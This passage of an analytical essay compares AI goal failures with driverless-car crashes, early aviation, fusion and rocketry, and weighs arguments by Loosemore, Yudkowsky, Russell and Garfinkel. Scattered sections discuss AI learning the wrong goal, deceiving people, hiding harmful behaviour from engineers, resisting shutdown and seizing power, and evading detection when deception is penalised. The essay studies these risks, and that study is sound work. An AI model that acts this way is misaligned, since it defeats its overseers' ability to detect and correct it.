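The same thing can happen in a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

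In a driving equivalent, a company trains its car in a simulated city and gives it one point each time it delivers a passenger to the terminal she names. The simulated airport has only a North Terminal, so the car could earn every point either by going where the passenger says or by following any sign with a picture of an aeroplane. It learns to follow the signs. Later the real airport opens a South Terminal. A passenger asks for it, and the car drives her smoothly to the North Terminal. If the car has no map of the new road or cannot read the new name, this is a competence failure. If it has the map, can read the name and would need only slight retraining to go there, it has learned the wrong goal.

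| Failure | What happens on the trip | Does the car meet its written objective? | Would better perception or steering help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence failure | The car slides into a barrier | No | Yes |
| Misspecified objective | The car arrives very quickly with a sick passenger | Yes | No, and it may make matters worse |
| Wrongly learned goal | The car drives smoothly to the wrong terminal | No | No |

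Langosco and colleagues found that the network pursued the coin far more reliably when they put it in a random location in just 2% of the training levels. The company could likewise send a few simulated passengers to a second terminal. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove because they had created it themselves. The company would have to think of the second terminal before anyone built it, and of every other coincidence in its simulated city.

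### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Real crashes are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. One useful test is whether the car would have done the same harm if it had correctly perceived its surroundings and predicted what would happen next. If not, the cause was a competence failure.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the circumstances in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the automated system was driving.

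The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB text quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 330 feet in that time. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system reclassified her several times. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, explains that the system reset its tracking each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around her as though she were standing still. A few milliseconds later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

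The car then slowed only gradually, because Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking, which tended to behave erratically. They had also turned off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Uber told investigators that Volvo's system was incompatible with its own, according to Streetsblog USA. That left the operator to step in, but the Inquirer reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device.

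This was a competence failure. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company had an interest in saying so, but the fix it described was to improve the software's perception, not change its objective. The developers had disabled the emergency brakes, but they had left emergencies to the operator, and there is no sign that the software recognised a pedestrian in danger and carried on for the sake of comfort. This weakens the objection that they had misspecified the objective by in effect ranking a smooth ride above a sudden stop. The crash provides very little evidence about the goals of AI, and better evidence that people may switch off a safeguard that raises too many false alarms.

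### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the taxi responded as it did. The taxi had performed well until then. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's finding that it had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car.

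Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the rest of the sequence. The woman fell out of view of the taxi's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the taxi's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. The software then mistook the frontal impact for a side collision and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It also failed to register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. The taxi dragged the woman 20 feet and injured her severely. A camera on the taxi's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track her.

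This looks more like a goal failure than the Tempe crash does. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* describes the taxi as "pursuing the prescribed goal" while it dragged her. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but a human driver would first want to know what the car had hit. The rule Cruise's engineers wrote seems not to have required this.

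Even so, it was mainly a competence failure. According to Exponent, the taxi pulled over because it misclassified the collision. Its software already included a better response, the emergency stop, which the taxi would presumably have used if it had classified the collision correctly. The missing condition made the error far more harmful because it allowed the taxi to move off based on a guess.

Neither crash is an early case of an AI pursuing its own goals, but the crashes also do not show that goal failures do not happen in cars. Crash reports are a poor place to look for goal failures because a car that competently pursues the wrong objective may not hit anything. It might instead make its passengers nauseous or stop for plastic bags, which the NTSB does not investigate.

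### Cummings's lessons from driverless cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser to the US highway safety agency, uses incidents like these to draw five general lessons about AI in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum). Its latest examples date from 2023. Unlike many people who make such comparisons, she names a mechanism that the two technologies share. Driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from their training data, one about the next steering input and the other about the next word.

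Cummings's first lesson is that removing the driver shifts human error from driving to writing the software, where it is harder to find. Proponents of driverless cars often say that drivers cause 94% of accidents, but the agency that published the figure meant only that the driver's error came last in a chain of causes. Cummings also warns that failures are hard to predict. Many driverless cars brake suddenly for reasons that she says are still unknown. By May 2022, the agency had received 758 complaints about sudden braking in two Tesla models.

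Two of Cummings's lessons come from other Cruise accidents. In June 2022 a Cruise taxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn too. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the taxi. Cummings concludes that statistical guesses cannot replace judgement when information is missing. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. Cummings takes this as a reason to keep models up to date as the world changes. Her last lesson is about whole systems, since cars that are individually safe can still bring a city's traffic to a halt. She wants regulators to limit where and how companies use AI, but she opposes a ban or even a pause.

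Her points about hidden errors and maintenance apply well to other kinds of AI, because developers also train those on data that goes out of date. Her claim that language models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough describes the models of 2023 and would need checking against later ones. All five lessons concern competence failures or the way companies and regulators handle them. Even if engineers acted on all five, they would not prevent a goal failure like the one in Tegmark's example, where the passenger gets sick.

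### Would a brilliant driver misunderstand its passenger?

Many people find Tegmark's car hard to believe in. To get through traffic at that speed, it would have to predict what dozens of other drivers were about to do. Surely it could also work out that its passenger would rather not vomit. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, builds this intuition into a general argument. His main target is a story in which people tell a superintelligence to make everyone happy, and it puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, despite their protests. I summarise his argument as follows, with the car in mind as a smaller case:

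Premise 1: An AI that could outwit all of humanity would understand the world, including people, extremely well.

The second premise is that it would therefore know that its reasoning and design might contain errors, and that protests from its makers were strong evidence of one.

Premise 3: If it carried on regardless, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they were not.

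The fourth premise is that an AI with such a contradiction at its core would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and would never have become so intelligent.

Conclusion: An AI that is both unstoppable and absurd about its instructions is incoherent, so we can dismiss stories about it.

By the same reasoning, a car could not be brilliant at driving and absurd about where or how its passenger wants to go.

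Premise 3 is the weak point. A reply in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that the AI in Yudkowsky's version of the story does not think itself infallible. It listens to the protests and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it doesn't act on this because nobody programmed it to want what they want. Similarly, a human taxi driver who takes the long way round to run up the meter knows that his passenger would prefer the short way, so he is dishonest without holding contradictory beliefs.

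Russell makes the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, where he says that making a driverless car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. He is replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who believes that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell accepts that the program might understand them very well, but argues that it will not treat them as problems if its objective leaves them out.

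Loosemore's argument depends on two meanings of "error". If the car believes that a closed bridge is open, it has made an error by the standard of its own objective, because it will arrive late. If it believes that its passenger feels ill, and she does, the belief is true. Her complaint shows that whoever set the objective made an error, but it gives a car whose only objective is to minimize travel time no reason to slow down. This also weakens Premise 4. A car that misjudges its braking distance will crash and be late, so training for speed will tend to correct the fault. Nausea doesn't delay the car, so the same training won't correct the driving that causes it, and the car can become highly skilled without learning to consider its passenger's comfort.

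Loosemore answers that designers could build the car differently, adding code that compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this, but feared that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking whether they minded, and argues that the danger arises only if the designers rank efficiency above everything else. He prefers a design in which a great many weak constraints jointly determine each action, so that no single instruction can override the rest. He answers the complaint that real designers may not take such care by saying that, in the stories he is attacking, disaster is supposed to follow even when designers have done their best.

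That is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it changes Loosemore's argument. He set out to show that the absurd machine was impossible, and he ends by describing a better one. How people connect the machine's understanding to its goals determines which machine they get.

A car could be designed to minimise journey time and have a separate language model for talking to passengers. It could explain kindly and accurately to a passenger why she feels ill while it takes the next roundabout at 60 miles an hour. This behaviour is coherent because the conversation has no connection to the steering. If the car instead aims to do what its passenger meant, Loosemore is right about it, since the better it understands her, the more gently it will drive.

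The difficult case is a car whose designers wanted it to do what passengers meant, and trained it by rewarding trips that drew no complaints. If everyone who felt ill during training said so, the car may have learned to avoid complaints instead of discomfort. If so, it will drive gently for passengers who complain and roughly for those who are too polite to complain. Understanding passengers better would only help it tell the two groups apart. The designers also could not have asked the finished car how to train it, because they had to choose the reward before the car understood much.

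So the reply rebuts the claim that such failures are incoherent, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Ordinary experience gives Loosemore some support, since current language models don't usually tell people who ask for the fastest way to the airport to ignore red lights, though AI agents have sometimes acted against their instructions. CoinRun supports the other side, but it shows only that a capable system can learn the wrong goal.

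### Where the car stops being a useful source

Driverless cars are good for explaining goal failure partly because goal failure in a car is not very frightening. A car has a narrow task and can only steer, brake and accelerate. However badly someone words a request to reach the airport, the car cannot borrow money or write a computer virus. A general-purpose agent with internet access might be able to do both, so it could do harm in many more ways if given the same careless request.

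The harm is also limited to what one vehicle can hit, although cars in a fleet run the same software and may share the same fault. Cummings describes a driver who was trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost contact with their operations centre. But the authorities can take a faulty fleet off the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash.

A driverless car that can't interpret its situation can usually stop. Cummings calls this an important safety feature. However, a stopped car may block an ambulance, and the woman in San Francisco was harmed because the taxi moved again after stopping. Russell doubts that people could stop a superintelligence at all, since staying in operation would help it achieve almost any objective. The same reasoning applies in principle to a car driving to the airport, but the car has no means of preventing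 people from stopping it.

Finally, a car has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. After the San Francisco crash, the accusation of concealment was against the company. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Koopman (2024) notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs after the crash and that the company cut its workforce by 24%. The taxi had no such interests to protect, and its camera had recorded the woman's legs. Engineers who test a car on a closed track have to worry that the streets will be different, but they don't have to worry that the car is behaving well in order to get onto the streets, as they might with a capable AI agent.

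## Building a technology and controlling it

A car without steering is useless, so the first car makers didn't need a regulator to make them include it. A bomb can destroy a city even if nobody can control the explosion. This difference matters for AI because companies will sell what works. If an AI that nobody can control is useless, developers will have to solve much of the control problem before they have a dangerous product. But if such an AI still works well, they may build a dangerous product before they know how to control it.

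Some control is *control that capability requires*, meaning that the machine cannot do its basic job without it. People want other control for safety or convenience, but a machine can be powerful without it. Many machines involve both kinds. A rocket that cannot keep its nose steady tumbles soon after launch, so its builders have to solve that problem to have a working rocket. But a steady rocket can still hit the wrong town if its builders aim it there. Tumbling resembles a competence failure, and flying steadily to the wrong target resembles a goal failure, although a rocket has no goal of its own.

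### The Wright brothers

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 flights in gliders, which he steered by shifting his weight. In August 1896 he lost control of one, fell and broke his neck. News of the accident encouraged the bicycle makers Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up flying. They decided that control was the central problem and worked on it for years before adding an engine to an aircraft.

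The Wright brothers began in 1899 with a kite whose wings they could twist by pulling cords. Twisting the wings gave one side more lift than the other, which made the kite roll, and a pilot could use the same method to level an aircraft that a gust had tipped. They then tested gliders on the beach at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, often flying them from the ground like kites, with nobody on board. When they did climb on, they stayed low over soft sand. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, so they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and measured the lift of up to 200 small model wings. The 1902 glider had much better wings, but it sometimes slid sideways out of a turn and spun into the sand until they gave it a movable rudder. They made hundreds of flights in it that autumn before building an aircraft with an engine, which flew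 on 17 December 1903.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had more money and an engine of about 52 horsepower, against the Wrights' 12. He put power ahead of control, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in the last three months of 1903. (Langley blamed the launching catapult, so his failure is not a clean test of his priorities.)

This history partly supports optimists about AI. The Wrights could not have built a useful aircraft first and learned to control it later. They also learned most of what they needed without risking a powered aircraft, and often without risking a person. AI developers can similarly run tests on small models, or on agents that act only in a simulated computer network. But the wind tunnel worked because air flows over a small wing much as it does over a large one. Nobody knows whether small and large models are as closely related,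 so developers learn less from testing a small one.

An aircraft can also stay up without steering. In 1896 one of Langley's unmanned steam-powered models flew for more than half a mile because its shape kept it level in calm air. Flight requires balance, which is different from going to a chosen place. The Wrights got both at once, because the twisting wings and rudder that levelled their aircraft also turned it. The control they needed to fly was nearly the same as the control they wanted, and an optimist has to argue that the same is true of AI.

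There is some reason to doubt that building a working AI agent requires learning to control it. A pilot chooses an aircraft's destination, but an AI agent makes many such choices itself. For an agent, the equivalent of staying in the air might be acting coherently and finishing tasks, and it could do both while pursuing the wrong aim.

Flying was still dangerous after pilots could control their aircraft, and safe airliners took decades longer to develop. In 1908 a propeller broke while Orville Wright was demonstrating an aircraft to the US Army, and the crash badly injured him and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

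### The hydrogen bomb and the fusion power plant

The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952. The explosion released about as much energy as ten million tons of TNT. Physicists were already trying to generate electricity from the same process, nuclear fusion, but almost 74 years later there is still no commercial fusion power plant.

In fusion, light atomic nuclei join together and release energy. The nuclei repel each other, so they join in large numbers only at something like 100 million degrees Celsius. The fuel also has to keep its heat long enough to give back more energy than it took to heat. In the 1950s the engineer John Lawson worked out how long that is. For deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, the condition is roughly:

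density × confinement time ≥ 2 × 10²⁰

Density here is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, and confinement time measures, in seconds, how long the fuel holds its heat. Fuel can meet the condition by being very dense for an instant or very thin for much longer.

In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb compresses and heats the fuel, making it so dense that it only needs to hold together for far less than a millionth of a second. Inertia holds it together that long, because even exploding matter takes a moment to fly apart. The designers don't need to keep the reaction steady, protect the container or collect the energy in a usable form.

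Most designs for a fusion power plant use magnetic fields to hold a gas about 250,000 times thinner than air. At that density, about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the gas has to keep its heat for about two seconds, and a commercial plant would have to maintain these conditions for long periods. The hot gas is unstable. A small bulge can grow until it touches the wall, where the gas cools and the reaction stops. Engineers must also protect the walls from neutrons, make fresh tritium, and produce more electricity than the plant uses. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which heats pellets of fuel with lasers, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. It was the first laboratory to achieve this kind of net gain, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

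Weapon designers could build a working bomb without fully understanding it. In March 1954, they expected a test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Pessimists can reasonably conclude from the history of fusion that people may learn to release a source of energy long before they can use it steadily. But the bomb and the power plant are different machines, and the bomb did not result from a failed attempt to build a power plant. If the operators of an experimental fusion reactor lose control of the gas, the reaction stops. A fusion power plant therefore needs control in order to work, as an aircraft does. The bomb is closer to the AI that pessimists fear, since it has its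 full effect without control. The history of fusion therefore cannot show that capable AI will arrive before controlled AI, because that depends on whether an AI needs control to be capable.

### Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue

Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case with a comparison to rockets in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a fictional dialogue. It is set in a world where people have aircraft and are thinking about rockets, but nobody has worked out the laws of motion and gravity. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute much like Yudkowsky's own, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso has heard that people at her institute fear malevolent spaceplanes, and he thinks she should be testing fins with aircraft engineers.

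Beth is right about the Moon. It moves at about one kilometre a second, so during a three-day journey it travels about 260,000 kilometres, or 75 times its own width. The Earth's gravity also bends the rocket's path. A somewhat stronger engine would shorten the journey, but the rocket would still miss.

The argument can be put like this:

Premise 1: Knowing how to make a rocket go fast is different from knowing how to make it reach a chosen place.

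Premise 2: The obvious way of aiming a rocket fails, and nobody in the dialogue has the theory that would explain why.

Premise 3: Work on engines and fins will not produce that theory.

The fourth premise is that AI developers are in the same position, because they know how to make systems more capable but have no theory of how to give them an aim the developers choose.

Conclusion: Making AI more capable will not make it pursue the aims its developers intend, so someone needs to work on the theory separately.

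In Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The problem looks useless because nobody plans to travel by cannonball, but Beth thinks that people who cannot solve it do not understand the harder problem of getting a rocket to the Moon either. Yudkowsky was defending his own institute's abstract mathematical research, which critics found remote from real AI.

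One objection is that AI developers do not have to aim perfectly before launch, because they can train a model, watch what it does and train it again. Rocket builders made adjustments too. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959, and Luna 2 hit it that September. Apollo 11's crew had four chances to correct their course on the way to the Moon and needed only one. Even without Newton, Beth's contemporaries might have learned a lot about aiming from a series of misses, which casts doubt on Premise 3.

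But these corrections were possible because engineers knew where the Moon was and could measure the rocket's distance from it. AI developers can observe a model's behavior, but they have no comparably reliable way to tell what goal it has learned. In the CoinRun experiment, the network behaved correctly throughout training even though it had learned the wrong goal. Developers can correct such a mistake only if they notice it. Yudkowsky also warns that nobody might survive a mistake, but that is a separate point from how hard it is to give an AI the right goal.

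In real rocketry, the theory needed for aiming also came before the power to launch, the reverse of the dialogue's order. Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687, 270 years before anyone launched a satellite. The engineers who aimed for the Moon inherited most of the theory they needed but lacked powerful engines, stable fuels and materials that could survive the heat. Chemists found some of the fuels through dangerous trial and error. Yudkowsky therefore had to invent a case in which power came first. His dialogue clearly illustrates the problem he fears, but it gives no independent evidence that AI has that problem. Premise 4 needs support from facts about AI, such as how poorly developers understand the models they train.

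### The argument that useful AI must be controllable

Some optimists think AI is more like an aircraft, because nobody wants to buy an uncontrolled one:

Premise 1: An assistant that ignores its users is a poor product.

Premise 2: To sell more capable assistants, developers must therefore learn to make them do what users want.

Conclusion: Control will improve along with capability, as it did in early aviation.

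The history of chatbots gives good evidence that learning to control a technology can make it more useful. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained a model with 1.3 billion weights to follow instructions, and that people preferred this model's answers to GPT-3's. Training the model to follow instructions had improved its usefulness more than making it over a hundred times larger.

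Ben Garfinkel gave a more careful version of the argument in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He was responding to stories like the one in which a factory owner gives a superintelligent AI the goal "maximize paperclip production" and the AI uses up the world's resources making paperclips. In such stories, the AI is already extremely capable when someone gives it a goal. Garfinkel said that in machine learning, developers usually start with a goal or some form of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains on that. He added that machines have learned behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying a helicopter, and he could not see why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

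Two years later, in an online discussion titled *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel gave the example of a house-cleaning robot rewarded only for minimising dust. He argued that its designers would notice their mistake during training, probably before the simulated robot had learned to work a door knob and certainly well before it could take over the world, and would then have no reason to sell it. To build a good robot cleaner, or an AI that plans cities, developers would first need better ways for a machine to learn what people prefer.

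On this view, developers who failed to solve the control problem would mostly have nothing to sell, just as the Wrights would have had no aircraft if they had not learned to control one. Garfinkel therefore thought that the risk of accidents could be low even if control is very hard. For a disaster to happen, training methods that seemed promising would have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and nobody would have to notice a serious problem until such a system existed. He doubted both. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, he would expect people to catch some failed or harmless deceptions first. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, which he considered more than high enough to justify a lot of work on the problem.

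A critic named Soren replied with 80 minutes of video. In *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, he says that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticizes do not appear in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made many of these worries famous. If he is right, the criticism is unfair to Bostrom, but the claims about how developers build AI do not depend on what Bostrom wrote.

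A bigger difficulty is that today's language models only partly fit the 2018 description, because the first stage of training gives them broad abilities before developers start to reward the behaviour they want. This order is closer to the paperclip story. Garfinkel's partial answer is that the first stage also gives a model a goal, which is to produce text that would not look out of place on the internet. Turning such a model into a brilliant novelist would mean changing its goal and its abilities together, since nobody can write down a formula for a good novel.

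He also concedes that a system's goals and abilities are separable to some degree. He suggests that a minus sign in the right place might have made the chess computer Deep Blue play to lose. It would probably have been worse at losing than it was at winning, but still quite good at it. An aircraft that loses its balance, by contrast, does not keep most of its abilities.

One commenter argued that a close link between goals and abilities could even be harmful, because developers might know which goal they wanted but find that every training method that produced a capable system also gave it some other goal. Garfinkel agreed with the point but was not too worried. He expected developers to have strong incentives to find better methods, and he thought no sane person would release a system that was obviously going to destroy them.

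### Behaviour that looks right to the customer

Even if everyone wants an obedient assistant, customers reward behaviour that looks right to them. Reliable control also has to cover situations when nobody is looking, or when the customer can't tell a good result from a bad one. Diners can taste the food but can't see the kitchen, so a restaurant with a dirty kitchen may do good business for years, which is why towns employ hygiene inspectors.

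The person judging an AI assistant often cannot easily check its answer. The Wrights had less of this problem, because a wing that only looked right would not have held them up. In its 2022 experiment, OpenAI used people's preferences both to train the small model and to measure its success. This is a sensible way to make a helpful product, but if the raters missed a confident mistake, the model could earn a high score for making it. Very rare failures are also hard for customers to punish, because an assistant that does something terrible in one conversation in ten million will lose few sales until that happens.

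A technology's users may also not control it. Another commenter in Garfinkel's discussion pointed to recommendation systems, automated advertising and stock trading, where a company can increase its profits by overriding the preferences of users or other investors. The company has a strong reason to control such a system itself, but much less reason to let anyone else control it.

A commenter named Ofer imagined a far more powerful version of the program that selects posts for Facebook users. If it kept people on the site by making them depressed, but avoided doing so whenever Facebook's engineers might notice, Ofer asked how confident anyone could be that this would be discovered. Garfinkel thought that such a program might cause addiction or polarisation, but nothing like human extinction. He argued that it would have no long-term objectives if Facebook rewarded it for the length of a single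 visit, and that it could do little except put posts in order. Ofer replied that Facebook also wants people to come back next month, so it has a reason to reward long-term results.

The point about limited actions is persuasive for a program that only sorts posts, but much less so for an agent that can write software and spend money. Ofer's reply also shows that commercial pressure can work against safety, since a system with long-term objectives has more to gain by hiding what it does.

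Garfinkel's best answer to worries about hidden faults is that developers will have many chances to find them. If progress is gradual, they will carry out many training runs over several years and use systems of intermediate ability in a wide range of jobs. He accepts that the risk would be higher if a single system suddenly leapt ahead. Researchers have since caught language models deceiving people in experiments, much as he expected. Whether such warnings help depends on how developers respond. Penalising every deception they catch may make a model deceive less, or it may only make the deception harder to catch, and a customer could not tell which had happened.

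### Nearer to flight or nearer to fusion

AI differs from flight in that a system can lose its intended aim and keep its abilities. The CoinRun network kept its skills, and Deep Blue with its minus sign would presumably have kept most of its skills too. A chatbot that ignores every question is useless, but an agent that slightly misunderstood its instructions could be more useful than no agent, so a company might well sell it.

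It also matters how much control reduces a technology's usefulness. The Wrights' glider flew better with a movable rudder, so they gave up very little by adding one. Elliot, another commenter in the discussion with Garfinkel, argued that AI will be different, because an AI that is not allowed to amass power has fewer ways to achieve its goal than one that may do anything. A developer who leaves out such limits could gain an advantage over more careful rivals. This is compatible with OpenAI's experiment, even though training there made the small model both more obedient and more useful. An assistant has to follow instructions to be useful, but it does not have to be a system that would refuse to seize power if it had the chance. Commercial pressure could therefore produce AI that follows instructions very well but do little to prevent it from seizing power.

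Finally, methods of control may or may not keep working as systems become more powerful. The Wrights worked out their wings and rudder on gliders, and the same controls worked on their powered aircraft a year later. Fusion was harder to control because hotter gas escaped in new ways. Early signs of success also misled researchers. In January 1958 British physicists announced that the neutrons from their ZETA machine probably came from fusion caused by heating the gas. By May they had found that instabilities in the gas were producing the neutrons.

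The most useful evidence about AI would come from comparing successive models trained with similar methods. If the more capable models also followed instructions more reliably, even on tasks where breaking them would improve performance, AI would look more like flight. If they completed more tasks but found new ways to break their instructions, AI would look more like a technology whose power had grown faster than people's ability to control it, even if the models sold well.

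## From a working demonstration to dependable operation

The driverless car is the best-documented case of a machine that worked long before anyone could depend on it. In July 1995 Carnegie Mellon University researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem set off across America in a modified minivan. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). A program called RALPH located the lane from video, using painted lines, ruts and the car ahead. It sometimes failed on new tarmac without markings, in low sun or in shadows, and the researchers then had to steer. They also worked the throttle and brake for the whole trip, according to *Navlab 5*, from the university's Robotics Institute.

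The team thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015 a car fitted out by the supplier Delphi did 99% of the driving on a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York. The rise from 98% to 99% understates twenty years of progress, because Delphi's car did much more than steer. But neither percentage measures how close a car is to driving without a person. The remaining 1% of Delphi's trip was 34 miles, and a car with nobody at the wheel would have to drive those too.

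Between the two trips, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 no vehicle finished the 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The 2007 race took place in a mock town on a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and cope with each other and with human drivers. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car won.

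Engineers took only 19 months to increase the distance a driverless car could cover in the desert from seven miles to 132. The public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 15 years later, when Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo reached one million miles without a human driver in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By June 2026, its count had reached 271.3 million. Waymo operated in 15 American cities that November, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

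The company has had more trouble on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes what followed. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It issued a recall in June and returned to freeways in July. In early November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the construction zone, and also stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country.

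Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. It was the company's sixth, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* in Roads & Bridges. Recalls of this kind are usually software updates. Waymo filed two more on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a police officer directs traffic. The company was still working on the freeway fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

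NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the fault behind the June recall. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. The first is a competence failure, the second is closer to a misspecified objective, and they need different repairs. If Waymo's first repair dealt with only one cause, that might explain why its cars did the same thing again in November.

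Waymo has had a similar experience with school buses, which American drivers must not pass while their red lights are flashing. It issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

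### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The same cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) announced the newest peer-reviewed comparison, which the company's own researchers conducted and *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted. Earlier comparisons matched Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, but not at the same times of day. The time of day matters because Waymo drives four times as large a share of its miles overnight as the average person does, and people crash far more often at night. Their crash rate between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekdays is two to five times the average.

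The researchers combined crash records with hourly traffic counts from the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's 127 million miles, driven in the same places, on the same days and at the same hours. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), which reprints most of the company's post, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer crashes with injuries, whoever was at fault, and 189 of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The rate of injury crashes was lower at every time of day. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the difference was statistically significant only in some late-evening and night-time periods, because such crashes are much rarer.

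Waymo also publishes running totals, adjusted for location but not for time of day. Up to March 2026, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that involved serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 50. The improvement was greatest at junctions, with 13 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 340. It was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 73 instead of 139, presumably because Waymo has little control over the driver behind.

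Waymo has a stake in these results, but it uses legally required crash reports and lists the ones it counted, so other researchers can repeat the work. CleanTechnica's editor argued that a fair comparison would use human drivers in equally new cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had already made a similar comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result: Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest vehicles, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of the gap.

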